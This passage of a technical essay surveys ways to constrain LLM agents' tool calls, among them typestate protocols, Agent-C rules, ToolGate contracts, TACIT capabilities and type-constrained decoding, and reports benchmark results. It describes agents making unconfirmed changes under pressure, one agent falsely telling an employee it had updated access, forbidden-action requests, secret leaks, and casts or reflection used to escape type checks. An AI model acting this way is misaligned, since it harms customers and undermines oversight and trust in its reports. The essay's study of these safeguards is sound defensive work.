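An action may have several possible outcomes because a tool's result can decide between them, as with `check_duplicate`. When Python defines the class, Concordat checks that the protocol has a final state, that final states allow no further actions, and that every permitted action leads to a state. It also checks that every state can be reached from the start and that a final state can be reached from every state. The last check rules out dead ends, but it doesn't ensure that the model will ever reach a final state.

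Concordat turns off parallel tool calls, so each call starts from the state that the previous one left. If the model calls a tool out of order or with invalid arguments, the library returns an error and doesn't run the tool. In the first live run, one tool disappeared from the list of available tools after the model had used it, and the model then treated the result it had received as doubtful. To prevent this, Sikaroudi changed the system prompt to explain that tools appear step by step, and made each result end with the actions that have become legal.

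A subclass could bypass the required call order by adding a shortcut, such as a `goodwill_refund` tool that goes straight from `start` to `executed`. Concordat checks for shortcuts when Python defines the subclass. It goes through the subclass's states and tracks which states the parent could be in at each point. The parent's own actions move this set forward, and new actions leave it unchanged. After `goodwill_refund`, the subclass is in `executed` but the parent could only be in `start`, so Concordat rejects the subclass and prints the skipped steps.

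The check compares only the names of states and actions. By its definition, it would pass a `goodwill_refund` tool that starts and ends in the `start` state, even if the tool's code sends money. A reviewer still has to read what each new tool does.

The protocol also has one state for the whole session and doesn't compare arguments, so the class above lets the model check C2, get the customer's approval for C2 and then call `issue_refund("C1")`. A witness that doesn't contain its charge allows the same mismatch, and the remedy is the same. `check_duplicate` should store the charge in the agent object, and `issue_refund` should take no argument.

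### Fifty airline tasks with impatient customers

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent has this rule in its prompt and can call any tool on every turn. The Concordat agent has a protocol with two states, `chatting` and `confirmed`. Lookup tools are legal in both states, but tools that change the database are legal only in `confirmed`. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to `confirmed`, and any other message moves it back to `chatting`.

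Neither agent broke the rule when the simulated customers cooperated. Sikaroudi then instructed the customers to answer the agent's first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. An agent could still complete every task by asking twice.

Under this pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made none. In one gpt-4.1 conversation, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights refused to confirm. The standard agent created a new booking nobody had requested and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, restated the change, and made the one correct change after the customer said yes.

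Concordat has zero violations by definition, because its gate and the measurement use the same test for whether the customer consented. The informative result is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes, and only two, both saying "go ahead", could arguably count as consent. The pressure test covered two models, one from April 2025, so it doesn't show how often the strongest current models would give in to pressure.

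The keyword test is also a poor measure of consent. As Sikaroudi notes, it would accept "yes, but not that one". A yes to some other question would also unlock all the tools, for any booking. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation such as a button. For the refund, the button should show the charge and the amount, and the host should store both.

The benchmark's scoring missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and 8 of those still received full reward because the database ended up as expected. A team that tests its refund agent only by checking the final balances would miss violations of condition 6, that the customer has confirmed, in the same way.

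### Rules that compare one call with another

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls. A rule for the duplicate check could look like this:

```text
before(
  issue_refund(charge_id = c1), True,
  f: check_duplicate(charge_id = c2),
  c1 == c2 && output(f) == "duplicate"
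)
```

Before any refund, the agent must have checked the same charge and received the result "duplicate". A rule can also read live records through functions that the tool's developer supplies, for example to compare the refund amount with the remaining balance. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes those records, so a refund host would still need its database transaction.

Agent-C keeps a log of every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the log and asks the SMT solver Z3 whether any continuation of the log could satisfy the rules. If none could, it rejects the call. For a `before` rule this is a lot of machinery, because the relevant events are all in the past and the host could simply look them up. The solver is more useful for rules about the future:

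```text
after(
  issue_refund(charge_id = c1), True,
  notify_customer(charge_id = c2), c1 == c2
)
```

In this version, `notify_customer` takes the charge as an argument, because Agent-C's `after` rules can't refer to results. Agent-C accepts a refund without a notice at first, because the notice may still follow. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the log, and the solver finds that the notice can no longer come. Agent-C then ends the session with an error. Its main theorem covers only sessions that end normally, so it doesn't guarantee that the customer gets the notice, and neither do Rust's affine types.

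Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The last column counts only tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93%, 100% | 77%, 80% |
| | Airline | 70%, 100% | 42%, 44% |
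| GPT-5 | Retail | 92%, 100% | 71%, 74% |
| | Airline | 71%, 100% | 38%, 43% |

They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as cancel a stranger's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

The gains in completed tasks may come partly from how completion is defined. An unrestricted agent that does what the customer wanted but breaks a rule gets no credit, so enforcing the rule can raise the score without making the agent better at the task.

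A larger problem with the perfect score for following the rules is that the model itself decides whether the customer has approved an action. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, and the rules require the agent to call it before any action that needs the customer's approval. The tool only writes an entry in the log, so a model that takes "just do it" for approval can call `action_confirmed`, cancel the order and comply with every rule. The `customer_confirmed: true` field has the same weakness. Concordat's keyword test is crude, but it checks the customer's own message.

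### Turning a company's policy into guards

Someone has to write such rules formally, since companies usually have them only as prose. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the list of tools and a worked example, and asked it to write the Agent-C rules. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent, the generated rules produced exactly the same results as the hand-written ones, with full compliance and 42% of tasks completed.

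The published rules for one tool, which returns a user's details, suggest that this test was too easy. The hand-written rule requires the requested user ID to match the one from an earlier identity lookup. Claude's rule requires a successful lookup but, as printed, accepts any user ID after it, so an agent could identify one customer and then read another's details. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. They tested the generated rules only with ordinary customers, who had no reason to ask for a stranger's data.

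Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) compile policy documents directly into code that guards each tool, without using a rule language. *NOMOS* (2026), which takes a similar approach, notes that they tested these guards on τ-bench's airline tasks. Such a guard can check that a ticket is refundable or that an amount is within a limit. However, *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that the generated Python guards can't access the conversation, so they can't check whether the customer has agreed.

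*PolicyGuard* has a language model read the conversation before each call and judge whether the call follows the policy. This approach can check for confirmation, but it replaces a fixed test with a fallible judgment and takes time. *NOMOS* reports that its own version of this check made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average.

*VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code before the agent runs, then uses a language model to fill in the code's arguments from the agent's data. If one of those arguments is `customer_confirmed`, the proof shows that the code handles both `true` and `false` correctly, but the language model still supplies the value.

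Other systems compile the policy into a graph of steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks where each of the customer's requests stands in the graph and gives the agent its next step. This raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all four attempts by an average of 20 percentage points. *STAGE* (2026) gives the model less control. A coordinator follows the graph, hands the model one limited task at a time, checks the result and chooses the next step. In this kind of design, the model can't put the steps in the wrong order, but the developer has to anticipate every route a conversation may need.

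### Contracts for thousands of tools

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a contract to every tool, written in the notation of Hoare logic, a classic system for reasoning about programs:

```text
{P} tool {Q}
```

`P` is a precondition on a recorded state, a table of facts that the host treats as true. `Q` is a postcondition on the tool's result. When the model describes what it needs, ToolGate searches for suitable tools and drops those whose preconditions fail. It then runs the best remaining tool and adds the result to the recorded state only if the postcondition holds. Otherwise, it discards the result and tries the next tool.

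In one of the paper's examples, the user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool requires only that the state contain a location. It returns a temperature and a description of the sky, but ToolGate discards this result because the humidity is missing. A second tool then supplies all three.

Discarding a reply that fails the postcondition and trying another tool is harmless for a weather report but dangerous for a refund. ToolGate checks the postcondition after the tool runs, so the check can't stop a payment. If `issue_refund` paid the customer but its reply lacked a required field, ToolGate would discard the reply, leave the recorded state unchanged and move on to another tool, which might pay the customer again. A tool with side effects needs its checks before the call, and an outcome like `Unclear` for replies that the host can't interpret.

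Liu, Peng and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web services, and on MCP-Universe, whose tasks use real MCP servers. With GPT-5.2, it passed between 86% and 93% of the tasks in ToolBench's three groups, about 3 points more than ToolChain\*, the best competing method. They also removed parts of the contracts to see how much each contributed. These are average success rates for GPT-5.2 on MCP-Universe:

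| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain\* | 51.5% |

The contracts add 19 points to ToolGate's score, but ToolGate is weak without them, scoring slightly below a simple depth-first search. Its 5.5-point lead over the best competitor is based on few tasks. In two of the three areas tested, ToolGate completed only two more tasks than that competitor, with 15 against 13 of 33 on code repositories and 36 against 34 of 40 on finance.

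Most of the benefit comes from checking results rather than preconditions. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls on MCP-Universe. The largest groups were calls with invented values (8.4%) and calls that returned nothing (6.3%). Calls missing an earlier step, the kind of error typestate addresses, accounted for 4.1%.

The ToolGate paper doesn't make clear what the preconditions checked. In the published algorithm, ToolGate tests a precondition before the model writes the tool's arguments, so the test can't depend on them. Yet the paper credits preconditions with catching invented IDs and badly formatted calls, which requires looking at the arguments. The paper's conclusion also describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate models, which doesn't match the rest of the paper.

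Liu, Peng and colleagues mention extracting structured descriptions from the tools' documentation, but they don't say who wrote the contracts. There are thousands, so probably nobody wrote them by hand. The printed examples are simple. The precondition for a video search is `exists(query)`, which a JSON Schema can express by making the field required. A contract for `issue_refund` would have to cover ownership, the duplicate check and the balance, and a web service's documentation rarely includes a shop's rules. The results therefore support checking tool results and simple requirements at scale, but provide little evidence about semantic preconditions.

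### What a refused call costs

A rejected call prevents an error only if the agent responds sensibly. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed 105 runs under pressure and the standard agent passed 112. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a test of this size could miss a moderate drop in the pass rate. Sikaroudi read the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent gave up after repeated refusals and transferred the customer to a human, whereas the standard agent made the change without permission.

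Sikaroudi then told the agent that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason for a transfer, and that it should restate the change and ask again. With these instructions and gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent passed 22 tasks and transferred fewer customers than the standard agent, which passed 20. Because the model changed along with the prompt, we can't tell from this experiment how much the instructions helped.

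Agents often handle refused tool calls badly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and staff support. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%. Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts of 14 models into four categories. On average, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup in 79.9% of the failures. In only 10.3%, the agent changed records wrongly without such an error.

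The first figure overstates how often errors caused the failure. Li and colleagues put each attempt in the first category that applied, starting with unrecovered errors, so an attempt with both an error and a wrong change counts only as an error. The error category also mixes refusals with ordinary lookup failures. Even so, that category covers 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures, so the problem isn't confined to weak models.

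In one example, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for write access. The agent tries to grant it, but the tool rejects the call with a message that the employee already has access to the application. The agent should revoke the old access and then grant the new one. Instead, it tells the employee that it has updated the access. The tool's precondition prevented a conflicting record, but the employee still got a false answer and no support ticket.

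The refusal in that example is accurate but gives no next step. "Revoke the read-only access first" would be more useful, just as naming the missing field helped the agent in Caldeira's banking demonstration. The host should also indicate when a refusal is final. ToolGate prompts the model to keep trying after a failure, including by calling the same tool with different parameters. That is reasonable for a video search, but a refund agent that did the same could respond to "the amount exceeds what remains refundable" by trying smaller amounts until one went through.

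Agent-C can avoid some of these exchanges. With an open-weight model, it can discard a rejected call during generation and have the model write another from the same point. Kamath and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare this with resending the whole prompt after each rejection. Discarding the call raised the share of retail tasks completed from 37% to 42% and used 40% fewer input tokens on the airline tasks. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities that the method needs, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again.

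A host can prevent refusals by redesigning its tools, but this can also lower the success rate. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one set of tools in 31 ways without changing what an agent could do with them. They ran 2,748 tasks on eleven models, nine of which they tested on every version. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on how the tools were presented.

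Merging all of a domain's tools into one, with an argument to select the operation, lowered performance by a median of 19 points. Splitting tools into narrower ones did little harm. For the refund, this favors a separate `refund_duplicate` tool over a general `manage_payment` tool with many modes.

Two of the rewrites closely resemble the designs that types encourage. One makes the agent exchange a value for a handle and pass the handle to the next tool, much as the refund host does with a successful duplicate check. The other replaces a single action with calls that open a transaction, fill in the arguments one at a time and commit. Liu, Tan and colleagues report that most of the open models fail with such multi-call protocols. The two closed models handled them better but struggled with large catalogs of tools, and the choice of schema changed each one's success rate by 32 points. Training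 fixed the failures on a version only if the training data included that version.

A refund protocol with a separate call for each step could therefore stop every unconfirmed refund and still leave more customers without a refund. The host can avoid many of those calls by looking up the stored duplicate check, showing the confirmation button as soon as the model proposes a refund, and sending the notice after the payment. The model then makes one call, and the host's typed code runs the remaining steps in order.

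## Agents that write typed programs instead of JSON calls

A host can run the steps of a refund in a fixed order only if a developer has written that order in advance. In some agents, the model writes the order itself by sending the host a short program that calls several tools. The host compiles the program before running any of it, so the compiler can check whether each call returns a type that the next call accepts.

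In Scala, a typed language that several of these systems use, the refund could look like this:

```scala
for
  c1        <- findCharge("C1")               // OwnedCharge
  c2        <- findCharge("C2")               // OwnedCharge
  duplicate <- checkDuplicate(c2, c1)         // DuplicateCharge
  confirmed <- askCustomer(duplicate)         // ConfirmedRefund
  refund    <- issueRefund(confirmed)         // RefundId
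do notifyCustomer(refund)
```

Each function returns either a value or nothing. The arrow names the value, and if there is none, the program stops at that line. `askCustomer` shows the customer a button and waits.

If the host keeps the constructors of these types private, `notifyCustomer("R1")` doesn't compile, because a string is not a `RefundId` and only `issueRefund` can create one. `issueRefund(duplicate)`, which skips the customer, doesn't compile either. With JSON calls, the host had to store each witness and give the model a handle to copy. In a typed program, the model writes a variable name, and the value stays inside the running program.

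Some incorrect programs still compile. `checkDuplicate(c1, c2)` has the right types but leads to C1 being mistakenly refunded. Scala also lets a program use `confirmed` twice, which Rust's ownership rule would prevent. The host therefore still needs the database statement that stops a second payment.

### Rejecting the whole program

If an agent issues a refund and then sends a notice as separate JSON calls, the refund has already gone out by the time a badly formed notice fails. When both calls are in one typed program, the compiler rejects the whole program before either runs. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a balance of 100. The model's code subtracts 50 and then returns text where the surrounding program requires an integer. The compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In Python, the subtraction would have run before the error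 appeared.

This covers only errors the compiler can find. If the mail server goes down after `issueRefund` runs, the customer gets the refund but no notice, even if the program is well typed.

Two other proposals check more than types before a plan runs. In *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026), each tool has a declaration of the state it expects and the state it leaves behind. One tool may follow another only if the later tool accepts every state the earlier one can leave. This applies typestate's ordering rules to a plan the model has just written, though the check is only as accurate as the declarations. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) lets the agent consult a validation tool while writing its program. Before adding a payment, the agent asks whether the call would be valid at that point, and the tool returns a list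 of missing checks.

### Capabilities in TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, the most thoroughly tested of these systems. TACIT is an MCP server, so any agent that can use MCP can connect to it. The agent sends Scala code as the argument of an ordinary tool call. The server compiles the code and either runs it or returns the compiler's errors, which the agent uses to try again. The server can also keep the program's variables from one turn to the next.

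TACIT mainly controls what the agent's code may do to the outside world. A capability is a value that a program must hold in order to have some effect, such as a file handle that permits writing to that file. Scala 3 can record in a type which capabilities a value can use:

```scala
val save  = (s: String) => f.write(s)   // String ->{f} Unit
val count = (s: String) => s.length     // String -> Int
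```

`f` is a file handle. The part in braces, the capture set, shows that `save` may use `f`. `count` has no capture set, so it is a pure function and can't write to a file, contact a server or print anything. The compiler works out these sets from the code. A pure function can be used wherever a function that uses `f` is allowed, but not the other way round.

TACIT uses this to protect confidential data. It puts such data in a container whose contents the agent's code can reach only through a method called `map`:

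```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]

secret.map(s => s.length)               // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })      // compile-time error
```

`map` applies a function to the contents and puts the result in a new container. The plain arrow in `T -> U` requires that function to be pure. The second function uses `f`, so its type is `String ->{f} String`, and the compiler rejects it. The compiler would also reject a function that sent the text over the network, because it would need a network capability.

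The code could also leak data by printing it, because the model reads the program's output. So when a program prints a `Classified` value, TACIT shows the real contents only on the user's screen and sends the model `Classified(****)`. STORM couldn't track data once a model had read it, but in TACIT the model can write code that puts a customer's address into a letter without reading the address.

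The drawback is that the model has to write that code without seeing the container's contents. If the task requires judgment about them, such as summarizing a confidential complaint, TACIT passes the text to a second model that the user trusts, for example one on the user's own machine. The summary also comes back inside a container.

Capabilities can also expire. TACIT grants file access for the duration of one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that would return a function that uses the access later. A shop could similarly grant its refund capability only inside a block that runs after the customer has confirmed.

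With `Classified`, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 leaked no secrets in their output across 131 trials per model. Without it, they leaked secrets in 1.5% and 8.4% of trials, respectively.

This guarantee covers only permission, so an agent that holds the refund capability may refund C1 as freely as C2. Odersky and colleagues state this limit explicitly: "We do not target hallucination or logical errors by the model."

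### Whether typed programs make agents more useful

Models have seen far less Scala than JSON or Python, and very little Scala with capture sets, so the extra safety could easily have made agents worse at their tasks. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. These are the shares of tasks completed:

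| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| | τ²-bench retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| | τ²-bench retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| | τ²-bench retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The gains on τ²-bench range from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, averaged over ten runs of each task. The loss on SWE-bench Lite is five issues. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs on τ²-bench needed a retry after a compile-time error, and those usually compiled after one or two more attempts.

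Odersky and colleagues credit the gains to structured results and the compiler's error messages. But the experiment changed two things at once. The agent wrote programs instead of single calls, and those programs had types. Programs may help even without types. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares two versions of a web agent, one that writes a detailed plan in JSON and one that writes Python. The Python version scored 1.9 to 28.0 points higher, depending on the website. The gap was largest on shopping sites, where the agent had to look up IDs and filter long lists of records.

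The types in TACIT's test were also weak where a refund tool would need them most. The airline function `cancelReservation` takes the booking's ID as a plain string and returns a `Reservation`. The flight search also takes the two airports and the date as plain strings. A program therefore compiles even if it swaps the airports or passes a flight number to `cancelReservation`. `Reservation` is an ordinary Scala case class, which any code can normally construct, so having one doesn't prove that the program looked anything up. The gains on τ²-bench therefore aren't evidence that branded or refined arguments help, because the tools didn't use them.

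LACUNA, a later system from much the same group, did worse. It gives the model more freedom than TACIT does, because the code the model writes can call the model again and control how the rest of the task proceeds. On 392 τ²-bench tasks with deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% and ordinary tool calling solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "on par with the baseline agent", which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs deepseek-v4-flash wrote for the retail tasks. With a smaller model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it rejected 3.2% on the retail tasks but 89% on the telecom tasks.

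The two studies used different models and prompts, so they don't show why one design gained and the other lost. I conclude only that typed programs can match tool calls when the tool functions are simple and the model writes the language well. Zhao and colleagues also suggest adding a refinement to a program's expected result, such as a bound on a number, but leave this to future work.

### Blocking type errors during generation

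When the type checker rejects a program, the agent has to call the model again. Type-constrained decoding is meant to avoid this by applying the type rules while the model is writing, much as strict mode applies a schema.

*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. When the model generates a trigger, such as the dot in `order.`, a monitor uses the kind of analysis tool that powers autocompletion in a code editor to find which names may follow. It then blocks every token that doesn't fit one of them. On Java methods from real projects, with six attempts per task, this raised the share that compiled by a relative 22% to 25% for four small models and 19% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

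A monitor can also enforce typestate, for instance by removing `read` from the permitted names once the program has closed a file. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated monitors for typestate and session types in Rust, but only among ten examples. They describe preconditions and postconditions as "beyond the scope of this work."

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the check to every token of a TypeScript program. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks only finished programs. Suppose `num` is a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` requires a string, but the model could still correct the call by adding `.toString()`. The decoder therefore searches for operations that lead from a number to a string. It permits `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`, which would pass the number itself. In the refund program,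 a decoder like this could stop the model at the opening quotation mark of `notifyCustomer("R1")`, since no operation turns a string into a `RefundId`.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Compile-time errors fell by more than half when the models wrote or translated programs. In relative terms, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations, but by 37.0% when the models repaired programs that didn't compile. Generating new programs took 39% to 52% longer.

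In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same six models and found the opposite, with unconstrained models solving more problems in almost every setting. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems in one benchmark without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

The cause was the decoder's type checker, which doesn't support all of TypeScript. In one example, the model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function to be defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the decoder doesn't. It blocked the rest of the name after `is`, and the model wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Of 4,231 programs that one model wrote without the decoder's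 constraints and that compiled, the decoder's checker would have rejected 982.

The two results are compatible. Mündler and colleagues knew that their checker was incomplete, so they kept every program that compiled without help and used the constraint only to regenerate the failures. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program. Training the models to avoid features the checker did not support narrowed the gap. When Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and used a checker that accepted every valid file, the constraint helped. For agents, these results favor letting the model write freely, compiling the result, and constraining the model only when it retries after a failure.

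Later work supports a wider range of rules. *ChopChop* (2025) lets developers program their own constraints. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies a monitor to invented package names, a problem similar to invented charge IDs. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) adds an SMT solver, so the decoder can block a division in a C program until the code has ruled out a zero divisor. A similar rule could block `issueRefund(c, amount)` until the model's program has compared the amount with the balance.

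That is not yet practical. In 77 tasks with CodeLlama-13B, about a quarter of the solver's checks timed out after five seconds. The decoder then accepted the token and relied on a later check to catch any error, but it could not backtrack if that check failed. Maghera and colleagues consider it more practical to check after each statement than after every token. They report how long the checks took, but not how many finished programs worked.

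An agent like TACIT's would gain little from any of these methods, because fewer than 8% of its programs needed a retry. LACUNA's agents could gain more, because they had many more programs rejected. But these methods need the model's token probabilities, so they mostly work only with open-weight models, as does Agent-C's regeneration of rejected calls.

### Escape hatches

Most typed languages let a programmer override the type checker. In Scala, the model could cast a string to a refund ID with `"R1".asInstanceOf[RefundId]`. Reflection, which finds classes and methods by name while the program runs, can reach a constructor that the host has made private. Human programmers use these features sparingly, and a reviewer can question them. A model that has just received a type error is likely to try one, and nobody reads its program before it runs.

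TACIT compiles the agent's code in Scala's safe mode, which forbids unchecked casts, reflection and annotations that suppress compiler checks. A host that accepts TypeScript from a model would need a similar ban on `any` and `as`. Safe mode also turns on strict null tracking, so the model can't pass `null` in place of a missing refund ID.

The types can't control programs outside Scala. If the host lets the agent start external commands, protection depends entirely on the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend running such agents in a sandbox as well.

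Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* describes capture-set checking as experimental but mature, and likely to become stable soon. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core type system, but not yet for safe mode as a whole.

Library code is the largest exception. A cache, for example, changes a stored table each time it saves a result, and safe mode would forbid that change inside a pure function. A developer can mark such a module `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts it without checking. The developer is responsible for ensuring that the table holds only earlier results.

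The shop's own tools require the same trust, because checking the model's program cannot show whether `askCustomer` also returns a `ConfirmedRefund` when the customer closes the window without clicking.

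## Agent errors that pass every type check

Suppose the shop's developers have done everything well: the host attaches a brand only after a lookup, every witness contains its charge, and `askCustomer` returns a `ConfirmedRefund` only after a click. The model can still request the wrong refund. Several recent benchmarks classify agents' mistakes in enough detail to suggest how often this happens.

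### Wrong values and wrong types

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, built WildToolBench from patterns in real users' conversations. It has 256 conversations with four tasks each. None of the 57 models they tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. For 16 of the models, Yu and colleagues assigned every error to one category. These are the shares for four of them, with the six categories of wrong action added together:

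| Model | Wrong type | Wrong value | Invented parameter | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.8% | 14.8% | 8.1% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 6.5% | 10.8% | 81.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.3% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 81.1% |

Wrong actions include refusing a task, choosing the wrong tool, repeating a call needlessly and stopping early. Type errors made up at most 3.5% of any model's errors, and each of the 16 models made at least 2.5 times as many value errors as type errors.

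"Type" here means the simple types of JSON Schema, such as string or integer. Some of the wrong values may be the wrong kind of identifier, such as an order ID in a charge field. A branded type backed by a lookup would catch those. Yu and colleagues don't divide the category further, so it gives only a rough upper limit on what better argument types could add.

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) reports a similar split in a different setting. Its system, developed at Apple, reads tool descriptions and writes test scenarios, each with a user's request and the calls that should answer it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the scenarios, and a stronger Gemini model scored them. Among the records with imperfect arguments, the main fault was an inaccurate value in 223 and a wrong type in 31. A judge model from another company also found inaccurate values to be the most common main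 fault by a wide margin. These mistakes occurred in synthetic scenarios, not in working agents. The scoring instructions also required a lower type score whenever a value was wrong, so the two counts aren't fully separate.

The worst results came from tools for Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Seven of them take a parameter called `ref`, which means the starting point in one tool, the version to compare against in another and the object to display in a third. All three are valid references, so a branded type called `GitRef` would accept the wrong one. Across 222 tools, those with more parameters tended to score lower, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). Each field a developer adds to support a check is one more value the model can get wrong, which is a reason to let the host fill in whatever it already knows.

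In the pilot by Sigdel and Baral, schemas changed the kind of error more than the number. With tools described in prose, each run averaged 5.39 calls that broke the input contract, 0.54 that failed when the tool ran and 0.93 that were valid but useless. With schemas, the averages were 3.72, 0 and 3.03. The total fell only from 6.86 to 6.75. Part of the shift between error types follows from the definitions, because only a valid call can count as valid but useless. The model, a tiny version of Qwen2.5, solved no task, so these averages may not hold for current agents.

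### Calls that come too early

Richer types can reach some of the errors that a schema misses, especially calls made in the wrong order. Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, gave agents travel-planning tools whose inputs are typed outputs of earlier tools. If `S` is the set of data types the agent has obtained so far, the rule is:

```text
tool T may run only if   inputs(T) ⊆ S
afterwards               S becomes S ∪ outputs(T)
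```

A type checker checks that each tool in a program receives the type of input it needs. In CostBench, the environment makes this check on each call as it arrives. One agent searched for locations, then skipped the first round of filtering and called the tool for the second, which needs the first round's output.

Across 381 tasks, GPT-4o made 318 calls whose inputs didn't exist yet, about a fifth of all its calls. Claude Sonnet 4 made 53, GPT-5 made one and Gemini 2.5 Pro made none. The correct sequence was in the prompt, so the better models of 2025 could mostly follow a stated order without a compiler to enforce it. A check that rejects such calls is still an easy safeguard to add, but it would rarely catch an error by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

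The rule doesn't prevent repetition, because `S` only grows, so a step is still allowed after it has run. GPT-5 repeated a successful step 11 times. Repeating a search wastes a little money, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice. Preventing a second refund requires a rule like Rust's ownership, which stops code from using a value again after it has been moved, or the database statement that enforces the same limit between calls.

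#### Acting before the evidence is complete

Agents do much worse when they have to work out what to check. The SafeActBench benchmark (Lin et al., October 2026) has 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases, the agent only judges whether a fixed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to investigate and then take the right actions, if any. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of the fixed actions correctly but fully succeeded on only 67.2% of all cases.

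The two groups contain different cases, so Lin and colleagues also ran three weaker configurations on the same 100 cases both ways. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the cases correctly when given all the evidence and a proposed action, but succeeded in only 28% to 52% on their own. The gap was only 5 to 13 percentage points in six of the eight configurations the researchers could compare when they supplied the proposed action in both versions and included actions that the agent should block or postpone. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in gathering evidence and constructing the action.

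The table below gives failure rates for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and for all ten configurations. The last two rows cover tasks with a fixed chain of actions.

| Failure | Claude Opus 5 | All ten | Equivalent in the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing the investigation, where no action was right | 34.9% | 21.7–62.9% | Turns the customer away without checking C2 |
| Acted before finishing the investigation | 38.8% | 37.0–66.9% | Calls `issue_refund` without a duplicate check |
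| Reached an action with a requirement missing | 36.4% | 12.1–80.3% | Calls `notify_customer` before it has a refund ID |
| Carried out at least one action but failed the task | 27.3% | 12.1–33.3% | Sends the money but no notice |

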